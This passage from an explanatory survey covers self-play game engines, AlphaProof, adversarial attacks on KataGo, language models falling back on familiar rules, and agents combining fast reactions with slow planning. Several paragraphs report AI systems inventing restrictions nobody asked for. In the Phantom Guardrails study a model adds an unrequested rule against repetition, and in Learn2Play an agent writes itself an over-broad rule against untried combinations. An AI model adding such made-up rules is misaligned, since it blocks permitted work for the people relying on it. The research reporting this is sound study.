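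Volunteers built an open version, Leela Chess Zero, which still competes with Stockfish. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) gave Leela a new kind of network, described in *Chessformer*, that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and adjusts how the squares influence one another based on the position. As in the original loop, they trained the network to predict game results and the distribution of moves that Leela's search had explored. The new network made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, whereas a major new version of a chess engine rarely gains more than 50. Leela later beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. Better intuition can therefore still improve a program that already searches very well.

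Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation this loop requires. The Go program KataGo, which *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes as its closest model, alternates between fast and full searches during training. Fast searches finish games sooner, which provides more results for training the value estimate, while full searches give the policy better moves to imitate. The best balance depends on the game. A schedule that helps a program finish long games of Go may not suit chess, where searching more positions thoroughly may be more useful.

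Self-play also has limits as a source of training positions. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) discusses an argument by Zhou and Riis that AlphaZero-style programs can learn to beat their opponents without learning the exact rule for perfect play, especially in impartial games such as Nim, where both players have the same moves available. Trudeau and Bowling noted that if every practice game begins from the opening position, the program gets little training on important positions deep in the game. One remedy is to start some games from stored positions.

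Games with hidden information, such as most card games, are harder because the program has no access to the true position. *MAPLE* (2026) extends AlphaZero to such games by searching several positions that fit what the player can see. It averages the move probabilities from these searches rather than their value estimates.

### From games to proofs

The loop is also used in mathematics. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's design. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A position is the set of statements still to prove, and a move is a tactic, a command that carries out one step of the argument. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and the search chooses among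 the tactics with almost the same formula as AlphaGo Zero's.

There are three main differences from the board-game programs:

- **Starting positions.** Mathematics has no opening position from which self-play can reach every problem, so the team used a language model to translate about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. The program gives priority to new problems and to those that it solves only some of the time.
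- **Search.** A game player has to commit to a move and then deal with the reply. AlphaProof keeps extending a single search tree until it finds a proof, finds a disproof or runs out of time.
- **Training targets.** The network learns the tactics used in successful proofs, not visit counts, and ignores failed attempts. Lean guarantees that a completed proof is correct, whereas a Go program can't be certain that its search chose the best move.

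As training went on, AlphaProof needed less search. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations. Among these systems, this is the clearest evidence that slow work during training can make later problems quicker to solve.

The effect resembles that of practice in people, who come to recognise answers they once had to work out. But the main phase of training alone took about 80,000 days of processor time, spread over thousands of Google's AI chips.

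More search still helped after training, though with diminishing returns. A 360-fold increase in average processor time per problem, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, raised the solve rate on Olympiad problems from 33.2% to 43.7%. For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues ran the whole training loop again on hundreds of thousands of variations of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions. With 500 days of processor time per problem, this raised the solve rate to 58.3%. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof used this method to solve three of the six problems, including the hardest.

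Some newer provers keep expert iteration but drop the tree search. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), a language model writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises its last attempt until the proof works or it reaches a set limit. Successful repairs become training examples for the next round. The slow component here is repeated revision with a reliable checker. *OptProver* (2026) also trains a language model by expert iteration. The first round improved the model most, and later rounds helped less and less. The model quickly learned to solve the easier problems, which left mostly long and difficult proofs.

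Language models that write whole proofs as text now do as well as tree search on some tests. Seed-Prover, one such model, solves 99.6% of the problems in MiniF2F, a standard collection of competition problems, matching AlphaProof's best result on a corrected version of the test. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) present a small open system modeled on AlphaProof that solves 50.8% with less than one ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. They argue that nobody yet knows whether small models with search can match large language models given the same computing budget.

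The strongest systems may combine learned intuition with search. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes an agent for proving conjectures about number sequences. Copies of Google's language model Gemini draft and revise proof outlines, and they can call AlphaProof to search for any missing steps.

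## Can search correct a wrong learned intuition?

Search can correct errors made by the network that guides it. Anthony and colleagues compare this to the way players correct a poor first impression by looking ahead. If the network rates a good move too low, a long enough search will usually find the move anyway. But if the network's evaluations of positions are wrong, a longer search may repeat the mistake.

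### When the network underrates the best move

In AlphaGo Zero, a move's score is its average value so far plus a bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior and few visits. Suppose the constant c in the bonus is 1.5 and the network strongly favours a move worth 0.5. A better move has had no visits, so the search counts its value as 0 and its score consists only of the bonus. If every simulation so far has gone to the favoured move, the search first tries the better one when

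1.5·P·√N > 0.5 + 1.5·(1 − P)·√N/(1 + N)

where P is the better move's prior, 1 − P is the favoured move's prior and N is the number of simulations so far. The right-hand side is the favoured move's score.

| Prior of the better move | Simulations before the search tries it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 78 |
| 0.01 | about 1,300 |
| 0.001 | about 113,000 |

Cutting the prior from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the wait almost 90 times as long, because the bonus grows only with the square root of N.

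On these assumptions, AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations per move in training would never reach a move with a prior below about 0.009. The next network learns from the search's visit counts, so training would push that prior even lower.

After its first visit, the better move must still catch up with the favoured one in visits, because the program normally plays the move it has visited most. If the better move turns out to be worth 0.8, the search will keep choosing it, and catching up will take about another 78 simulations in the first row of the table and another 113,000 in the last.

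AlphaGo Zero addresses this by mixing random noise into the priors during training. If the noise raises a move's prior from 0.001 to 0.026, the search tries the move after about 240 simulations instead of 113,000. Most moves get very little noise in any one search, but over millions of games a neglected move will get many chances. If it does well, the search visits it more often, and training on those visit counts raises its prior in the next network. But the program adds noise only to the moves in the current position, so it can still overlook a strong reply several moves ahead.

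The Hex program instead relies on its exploration term, c√(ln N / n). This term is infinite for a move with no visits, so the search has to try every move in the current position once. Anthony and colleagues point out that their network therefore never learns to disregard a move completely. They don't know whether adding noise would also have helped.

Trying every move once takes only a small share of the search on a 9×9 Hex board, at most 81 of 10,000 simulations. On an empty Go board, it would take 361 of AlphaGo Zero's 1,600. A single simulation can also mislead the search. In the Hex program's network-guided search, the exploration constant c is only 0.05. If a move with a prior of 0.001 loses its first simulation, its exploration term is only about 0.15 and its network bonus 0.05, even at the end of the search. Leaving aside the program's other estimates, the search won't return to that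 move while another is winning half its simulations.

### When the network misjudges the position

More simulations eventually overcome a low prior, provided the network gives the good position a high value once the search reaches it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a case where the network fails to do this in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero.

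Researchers trained a program only to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its internal workings. The attacking program plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo can treat a large, ring-shaped group of its own stones as safe when the opponent is about to capture it.

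| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is normally much stronger than the best human players. Search helped, but it was not a practical defence because ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

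In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A likely reason is that search averages the network's evaluations of many positions. If each evaluation is wrong by 0.5 in a random direction, the average of 100 independent evaluations is wrong by only about 0.05. But if the error is the same in every position that contains the ring, the average is still wrong by 0.5, however many positions the search examines. Search exposes the error only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

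Other Go programs share the weakness, and a human can exploit it too. Without further training, the attacker, which loses to amateurs, beat two other strong Go programs in 6.1% and 3.5% of games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

### Attempts to fix the blind spot

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a later version that used only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 simulations per move.

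Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own approach, which by then had run for longer and included more positions. The second was a nine-round arms race that alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and the attacker to beat the latest KataGo. The third used a vision transformer, trained to a professional level of play, instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have difficulty recognising that a long chain of stones forms a ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

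| Defence | Simulations per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks the program had already faced but failed against new ones, most of which used variations on the same ring. People handle these variations easily, but what the network had learned about one did not carry over reliably to the next. Another attacker exploited an unrelated mistake to win 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 simulations.

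The defences increased the computation needed for an attack, and the 4% result shows that search can be effective once the network has improved. But the attacker that won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations was trained with only about a quarter as much computation as the defender.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because the vision transformer had it too. A program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent that exploits an error both sides make. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, or finding attacks with little enough compute that programs can train against many more of them.

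In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, it reduced the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. But recorded games can't adapt to a new network, and other defences had also stopped them. Ju and colleagues trained both networks in this comparison on human games, so self-play can't be the whole explanation for the blind spot. Human games may contain too few large rings for a network to learn from.

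### Language models and altered rules

A language model's written reasoning comes from the same network as its first answer, so a familiar pattern can affect both.

An early test used chess with the knights and bishops swapped in the starting position. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave language models four-move openings and asked whether every move was legal. Half the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it scored 87.8% on ordinary chess and 53.6% on the altered version. It had interpreted the change correctly, because it always gave the right squares when asked where the knights and bishops now started.

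Step-by-step reasoning helped far more with ordinary chess than with the altered version. Without it, GPT-4 scored 73.8% on the ordinary game and exactly 50% on the altered one. In base-9 addition, worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39% with none to 88% with 16, still below its nearly perfect accuracy in base 10.

Since GPT-4, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, but the problem remained in the models of 2025. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 and the open model Qwen3-32B fell back on standard solutions to puzzles that had been subtly changed. One puzzle resembled the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The instructions stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but a model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the usual puzzle.

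Smaller models behaved similarly in arithmetic. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on problems that contradicted what it had learned. One problem changed the order of operations, but the model still used the normal order.

Longer reasoning can even reduce accuracy. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could work out the hidden rules of modified games, including chess, blackjack and poker. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one unusual chess rule, models without extended reasoning scored 55–65%, while reasoning models scored below 25%. A wrong assumption early in a chain of reasoning can cause errors in every later step.

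Familiarity also matters when the rules stay the same. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were common openings, a third came from ten random moves by each side, and a third had pieces scattered at random. The table shows how often two models proposed an illegal move at their lowest reasoning settings.

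| Model | Common openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The scattered positions may also be harder to play well, but that doesn't explain the illegal moves, because a bishop moves the same way in every position. Leela Chess Zero, whose search applies the exact rules, made no illegal moves.

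Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate reduced its average loss per move by 65% in the scattered positions. It still lost the equivalent of three pawns per move there, compared with about a tenth of a pawn in common openings, although it used five times as many tokens. The three-pawn figure counts each illegal move as a loss of ten pawns, so it reflects illegal moves as well as poor strategy.

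### Do the newest models still do this?

Models from late 2026 can learn rules that contradict common sense, at least when they can play a game several times. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times and could use what they learned from earlier attempts. The table shows normalised scores.

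| Player | Best attempt | Average of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 |
| Best human | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Top five humans | 75.1 | 47.1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher average score than the best human, and its scores rose by 23 points between its early and late attempts. The best human had a higher peak score, but Li and colleagues selected the top human players by peak score, which favors the humans on that measure. The top human players also tried a wider variety of strategies and repeated themselves less.

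The agents' main weakness was that they sometimes stopped exploring once a strategy partly worked. They could also draw the wrong lesson from a failure. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent based on Claude Opus 5 responded to a failed combination by writing itself a rule against many others, including one that would have succeeded. Keeping complete records of past attempts preserves the evidence needed to correct such a rule. Agents using Kimi K3 had an average score of 48.0 with complete records and 40.4 with written lessons. Agents using Claude Opus 5 did about equally well with either method.

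These scores can't separate the effect of old expectations from the general difficulty of discovering hidden rules. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) isolates the effect of expectations better. A language model examined records of an agent's moves and proposed rules to prevent failures. When the records contained a harmless repeated move, the model invented a rule against repetition in 13 of 60 trials. Many board games restrict repetition, but this task did not. The model invented no rules in 180 trials where the pattern didn't resemble any familiar rule. In another comparison, it invented rules in 15 of 60 trials, but in none when told that its list of rules was complete. A clear instruction can therefore be enough to correct a wrong expectation, although one failed in the Tower of Hanoi example.

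Recognising a familiar game is useful when the solution is the same. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) includes disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. In one, players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, every winning set is a row, column or diagonal. Models often recognised the game from its rules and played the disguised versions about as well as the original, though they needed more reasoning for the harder disguises.

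Researchers have done less to test what happens when a rule changes during play. *Reason to Play* (2026) compares frontier reasoning models with people learning unfamiliar games, but none of its games reverses a rule the player has learned. The paper recommends adding games that do, such as one where an object is safe on one level and lethal on the next. Such games would be the closest equivalent of the experiments in which people practised one response and then had to switch.

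### How similar are these failures to human ones?

Familiarity affects which options people and programs examine. Chess players who knew the smothered mate kept looking at the squares it involved, and a Go program spends most of its simulations on moves with high priors. Both may examine a good alternative too little to find out how good it is.

Time pressure and effort matter less for programs than for people. People who had practised a key press repeated it by mistake mostly when they were rushed, whereas KataGo lost most of its games even with more than an hour per move. A program also runs all the simulations it is given, while a person with unlimited time may stop early because thinking is tiring or the first answer feels right.

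The failures also differ in whether the necessary knowledge was missing or unused. The masters who missed the shorter mate knew enough to find it but didn't use that knowledge. Similarly, a network that gives a good move a low prior may still evaluate the resulting position correctly once the search reaches it. KataGo, however, misevaluates the ring even when it is on the board. A novice can learn to defend against the attack from a short explanation, while KataGo needed many training games and remained vulnerable to variations.

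Wu and colleagues expect that people would also do worse under altered rules if they had to hurry, but not if they had enough time to think and revise. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from outside games. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine language models, answering without extended reasoning, got 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones right. The 100 people tested, who had no time limit, got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right.

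The models' errors came partly from memory. The better they had memorised a riddle, the more likely they were to get its altered version wrong. But the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so most of the people tested had no remembered solution to mislead them. A fairer comparison would use people who have memorised the original riddles.

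## How do language-model agents combine fast reactions with slow planning?

A chess program can search for a minute because the board stays the same while it searches. Most video games are real-time environments, which keep changing while the agent decides what to do. In *The Latent Bridge*, Li and Shi (2026) wanted an agent that could act 15 times a second, but the reasoning model they used needs about 1.5 seconds for each response, and the agent should make about 22 moves in that time.

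The strongest models of late 2026 still do much worse when a game doesn't wait for them. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) compares two versions of the same minigames, one that runs continuously and one that waits for the agent. At the highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra solved 66% of the tasks when the game waited and 9% when it did not. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57% and 5%. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to its highest tested setting increased its success rate from 58% to 66% when the game waited, but only from 8% to 9% when the game kept running.

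Designers pair a fast component that keeps the agent acting with a slow one that plans. The designs differ mainly in how the plan reaches the fast component.

### Taking turns

*SWIFTSAGE* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent, inspired by dual-process theory, that switches between two language models. It plays ScienceWorld, a text game with 30 types of simulated science task, such as boiling water or testing whether an object conducts electricity. The agent issues commands like "pick up metal pot" and receives a text description of what happens. Slow planning uses more computation, but it doesn't make the agent miss a move because the game waits for each command.

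The fast component, Swift, is a small model with 770 million parameters, trained to imitate successful solutions. It proposes the next action based on the last ten actions and their results. The slow component, Sage, is GPT-4 with two prompts. The first has GPT-4 identify the objects the task requires, the ones still missing, the subgoals, the next subgoal, and any mistakes that need fixing. The second has it turn the next subgoal into a list of actions, typically about five.

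Swift starts each task. Sage takes over if any of these things happens:

- Five actions in a row earn no points.
- Swift proposes an action that the game does not allow.
- Swift proposes a critical action, such as giving the final answer.
- The game's reply shows that something has gone wrong.

Suppose the stove is broken. Swift learned only from correct solutions, so it tends to keep trying to turn the stove on. The error message triggers a switch to Sage, which can plan to look for another source of heat. Swift resumes when Sage's list of actions runs out or when two of them fail in a row.

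| Tasks | Swift alone | SwiftSage with GPT-3.5 | SwiftSage with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 78.7 | 72.8 | 92.2 |
| Medium | 32.9 | 55.3 | 77.8 |
| Long | 35.6 | 58.0 | 83.0 |
| All | 49.2 | 62.2 | 84.7 |

Scores run from 0 to 100. Planning helped most on longer tasks. On boiling, for example, Swift scored 15 alone and 97 with GPT-4. But GPT-3.5, the weaker planner, lowered the average on short tasks, many of which Swift could already do. When the task was to find a plant, Swift scored 94 alone and 58 with GPT-3.5.

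Lin and colleagues report no score for Sage alone, so it is unclear how much Swift contributes. Three other agents that used GPT-4 for every action scored between 34 and 45, but they lacked Sage's prompts and had only one or two example solutions for each type of task, while Swift had trained on about 62,000 examples of correct actions. The clearest benefit of switching between Swift and Sage was that it used fewer GPT-4 tokens, about 760 per action compared with between 1,860 and 2,980 for the other three agents.

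SwiftSage's switching rules are fixed, whereas some newer agents, such as the one in *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026), call the planner when the fast component is uncertain.

### Running side by side

In a real-time game, an agent that alternates between its fast and slow components stops playing while the slow one plans. The two can instead run at the same time, with the slow component updating the fast one's instructions.

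Several groups have tried combining fast reactions with slow planning in Overcooked, a game in which players share a kitchen and must fill orders before they expire. Jijia Liu and colleagues built an early example, described in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023). GPT-3.5 is the "Slow Mind" that interprets what the human partner wants, a smaller language model makes quicker decisions, and a script carries out the movements. They report that the agent did well on game score, response time and human preference.

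Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, argue against using a small language model as the fast component. In their tests, models with fewer than 20 billion parameters usually responded quickly but took few actions that earned points. Their system, DPT-Agent, instead uses a finite-state machine, an ordinary program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and has rules for what to do in each. By default it works on the order with the least time left, preparing the ingredients, assembling the burger and serving it. It responds almost instantly, in a kitchen that changes four times a second.

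The slow component is a language model that infers the partner's habits from their actions, reviews the game so far to write guidelines, and uses both to write short pieces of code that change the machine's priorities. For example, the code might make the machine prepare more beef whenever fewer than three portions are cooked or cooking. The machine keeps following its existing rules until new code arrives.

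Zhang and colleagues first tested DPT-Agent without a partner, leaving out the part that infers a partner's habits. The agent earned 15 to 25 points for each completed order and lost 10 for each missed one.

| Language model | Score when it chose every action | Score in DPT-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70b | −42.5 | 60.0 |
| o3-mini | −20.5 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.5 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 20.5 |

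The reasoning models were too slow to play by themselves. DeepSeek-R1-70b, for example, took nearly seven seconds to choose each action. Adding the finite-state machine made them able to play, but the machine scored 65 with no language model, and DPT-Agent did not reach that score with any of the 15 models tested. The slow component therefore made a good fast component worse in this kitchen game. The comparison favours the machine in one respect, because people wrote its rules specifically for this game.

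Planning might be more useful with a partner whose behaviour varies. In an experiment that produced usable data from 68 students, each student played with four agents. All four had the finite-state machine and GPT-4o-mini, but DPT-Agent ran more processes in the background. On one map, teams with DPT-Agent averaged 112 points, against 99 and 98 with two standard ways of prompting the model. On the other, they averaged 161, against 115 and 120. When DPT-Agent didn't make inferences about its partner, the averages fell to 103 and 152. None of the agents used the finite-state machine alone, so the students might have done as well with that.

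A trained policy can also serve as the fast component. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, Nair and Karim (2026) trained a squad of five fighters that share one policy. Every five seconds, a language model with 7 billion parameters reads the state of the battle and picks one of four tactics, which the policy receives as an extra input. For comparison, a squad with the same kind of policy fought without the language model.

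The language model raised the squad's win rate from 11% to 24% against an opponent that changed tactics during the fight, but its advice was counterproductive against an aggressive opponent. The model chose to surround the opponent in 84% of its 2,430 decisions, regardless of which opponent the squad faced. Much of the gain may therefore have come from surrounding the opponent more often, which a fixed instruction could also achieve.

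### Reading an unfinished plan

In DPT-Agent, the language model has to finish its response before the fast component can use it. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes AgileThinker, which removes this delay by letting the fast component read the planner's unfinished reasoning.

The researchers tested the agent in three simple games. In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic. In Snake, it collects food that soon disappears, while avoiding obstacles and its own growing body. In a version of Overcooked, it works with a scripted partner. To make the results independent of hardware, they measured time in tokens. At a setting of 8,000 tokens per step, the game advances each time the model has had time to generate that many. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, it continues in the same direction, or stands still in Overcooked.

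The planner is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The fast component, called the reactive thread, is DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning. With 8,000 tokens per step and 2,000 of them reserved for the reactive thread, one step goes like this:

1. The planner continues reasoning about a snapshot of the game, which may be several steps old.
2. After 6,000 tokens' worth of time, the reactive thread receives the current state of the game and everything the planner has written so far.
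3. The reactive thread chooses an action within the remaining 2,000 tokens, while the planner keeps writing.
4. The game carries out the action and moves on.

The prompt for AgileThinker's reactive thread states that the planner's advice may be out of date and should be treated as a reference, not an order. In one game of Snake, DeepSeek-V3 without the planner went for the nearest food and crashed three steps later. In AgileThinker, the planner had worked out from an older snapshot that this food led into a trap and would still be there later. The reactive thread read this reasoning and headed for safer food.

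The table shows average scores over the three games. A score of 1 is the best result any agent achieved.

| Difficulty | Tokens per step | Reactive model alone | Planner alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Medium | 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
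| Hard | 8,000 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

AgileThinker, which combines a reactive model with a planner, was clearly better than either alone when the game was too hard for quick answers and too fast for complete plans. Even then, it did not always score higher. In medium-difficulty Snake with 4,000 tokens per step, it scored 0.42 and the reactive model alone scored 0.48. The reactive model alone also did just as well as AgileThinker in easy games, as did the planner alone when there was plenty of time.

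Performance also depends on how the two threads divide the time. If the reactive thread has too few tokens, it can't use the planner's advice or finish its answer, but with too many it starts early and misses the planner's later reasoning in that step. The best allowance was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

These games are very slow by ordinary standards. DeepSeek's models took about 0.047 seconds per token, so 8,000 tokens took a little over six minutes. When Wen and colleagues repeated the test with a real clock, the game advanced once every six minutes, far slower than 15 actions a second. AgileThinker still scored highest in all three games, which confirms that tokens are a reasonable measure of time. In Freeway, it scored 0.88, against 0.24 for the reactive model and 0.12 for the planner.

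### Does the advantage come from extra computation?

AgileThinker runs two models at once, while the agents it is compared with run only one. To check whether this explains its advantage, Wen and colleagues made the two models take turns generating tokens, so that together they had no more capacity than a single model. AgileThinker's average score fell from 0.77 to 0.72, still far above the reactive model's 0.39 and the planner's 0.11.

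The agents have the same token limit, but the reactive model usually finishes its answer well within it. Making it reason for longer doesn't easily solve this. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 the reactive role and cut off its reasoning at the end of each step, it often produced no action, and it scored 0 in medium-difficulty Freeway.

The two components also came from different models. A further experiment used DeepSeek-V3.2 for both, with extended reasoning off for the reactive thread and on for the planner. The table shows average scores on hard games.

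| Tokens per step | Reactive thread alone | Planner alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 16,000 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 8,000 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 4,000 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

A single model can therefore handle both fast reactions and slow planning. Combining the two works much better than using either alone at intermediate speeds, but at the slowest and fastest settings, one component did slightly better alone. Wen and colleagues report no experiment that held both the model and the computing budget equal. They also did not compare AgileThinker with a model trained to manage its own time, as in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026).

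### Sharing internal states

All the agents described so far pass plans between components as text, code or a choice of tactic. Li and Shi asked whether one model could influence another more directly, through its internal states. They used two open models of similar size and changed neither. The fast model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, looks at the screen and chooses an action about 15 times a second. A small output layer, trained to copy expert players, converts the fast model's internal state into the action. The slow model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, reads a description of the game and produces advice about once a second, so the fast model uses each piece of advice for about 15 actions.

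In the text version, the fast model receives the advice as about 300 characters at the end of its prompt. The other version, the Latent Bridge, uses the numbers that the slow model computes internally as it writes. A small network converts the numbers for the last eight tokens into eight vectors, in the same format that the fast model uses for words. The fast model processes these vectors like eight extra tokens at the start of its prompt. The vectors don't correspond to readable text, and the words closest to them look random.

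Li and Shi trained only this small connecting network. The aim was for the vectors to have the same effect on the fast model's choices as the text advice. The training measured the difference as

Σ π_L(a) ln(π_L(a)/π_T(a))

where π_L(a) and π_T(a) are the probabilities of action a with the vectors and with the text, and the sum covers all actions. Suppose there are two actions, and the text gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the vectors give the same probabilities, the difference is 0. If they give 0.5 to each, it is 0.22. The network thus learned to imitate the effect of text, and its training did not reward it for winning.

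The table shows average scores over 12 attempts at each of seven Atari games. Each version picked actions from the probabilities using whichever method had suited it best on separate attempts.

| Game | Fast model alone | With text | With the Latent Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 273 | 401 | 628 |
| Road Runner | 0 | 475 | 608 |
| River Raid | 994 | 639 | 566 |
| Seaquest | 57 | 143 | 125 |
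| Q*bert | 65 | 185 | 146 |
| Enduro | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Space Invaders | 135 | 162 | 142 |

The Latent Bridge beat text in Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. In the other five games, the difference between the Latent Bridge and text could easily be due to chance.

The Road Runner result is less impressive than it looks. The fast model scored 0 because its output layer usually selected no action, even when an enemy was approaching. After Li and Shi retrained that layer to handle added advice, all three versions did about equally well.

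Ms. Pac-Man provides better evidence. The researchers tested whether the content of the vectors mattered by replacing them with zeros or random numbers. The agent scored 666 with the real vectors, 408 with zeros and 410 with random numbers. All three scores beat the fast model alone. The researchers attribute about 40% of the improvement to the extra positions in the prompt, whatever they contain, and the other 60% to what the connecting network had learned. In River Raid, the learned content lowered the score, from more than 1,000 with zeros or random numbers to 360 with the real vectors.

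Giving the fast model advice as both text and vectors reduced the best Road Runner score from 608 to 25, probably because its output layer had never received the two together. Adding older messages to the text also lowered scores because they described situations that had passed.

The Latent Bridge helped mostly where text advice helped. Across the seven games and a driving simulator, their gains were strongly correlated (r = 0.93), partly because one was trained to imitate the other. In the driving simulator, neither helped, even on a route that required planned turns. Li and Shi recommend trying text first, because if it does not help, the Latent Bridge probably won't either.

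The comparison between text and vectors is fair because both versions use the same two models. The comparison with the fast model alone is less fair because that version lacks the 8-billion-parameter planner. There is no score for the slow model alone, which would have acted less than once a second. The reported scores come from a version that processed every image from scratch, so they measure how good the agent's choices were, not whether it could keep up with 15 actions a second.

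### Two routines in one model

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs two routines on the same model, so they can share internal states without a trained connection. A language model normally stores the results of its calculations for each token to avoid repeating them. In this system, each routine has its own section of that memory, and one routine can read another's section directly. The action routine can therefore access the planner's latest reasoning without processing it again as text.

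One such agent was tested on two scenarios from the shooting game Doom: collecting health packs and fighting through a corridor of enemies. A background routine works out what the agent should do, such as turn right until it is aiming at the rightmost enemy. The action routine translates this into an action for each frame, and stops as soon as the choice is clear.

The comparison tested one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in three setups. The first wrote a short paragraph of reasoning before every action, the second chose each action immediately, and the third ran both routines together. Over 100 attempts at each scenario, the combined agent reacted much faster than the one that stopped to reason and kept the benefits of reasoning. Yakushev and colleagues describe this as a demonstration of a basic capability, not as the best possible play.

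The comparison uses the same model but not the same amount of computation. The researchers measured delay in forward passes (single runs through the network), and one pass can produce a token for each routine. In a separate speed test, the model generated 96 tokens a second with one routine and 169 with two. Each routine ran about 12% slower than it would have alone, but the agent as a whole did considerably more computation.

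The model also designed its own routines from a description of the game. They performed well in the health-pack scenario but worse in the corridor.

### Planning between attempts

Some newer systems avoid running a planner during play. *AutoPILOT* (2026) uses a general model to play in real time without extra training. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) uses a fast "student" that plays the game alone and a slow "teacher" that studies the student's failures before the next attempt. The teacher can take as long as it needs because the game is not running. As in expert iteration, the slow work is meant to improve later quick choices. However, the teacher can't help with an unexpected problem until the attempt is over.

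## How should an agent decide when to stop and think?

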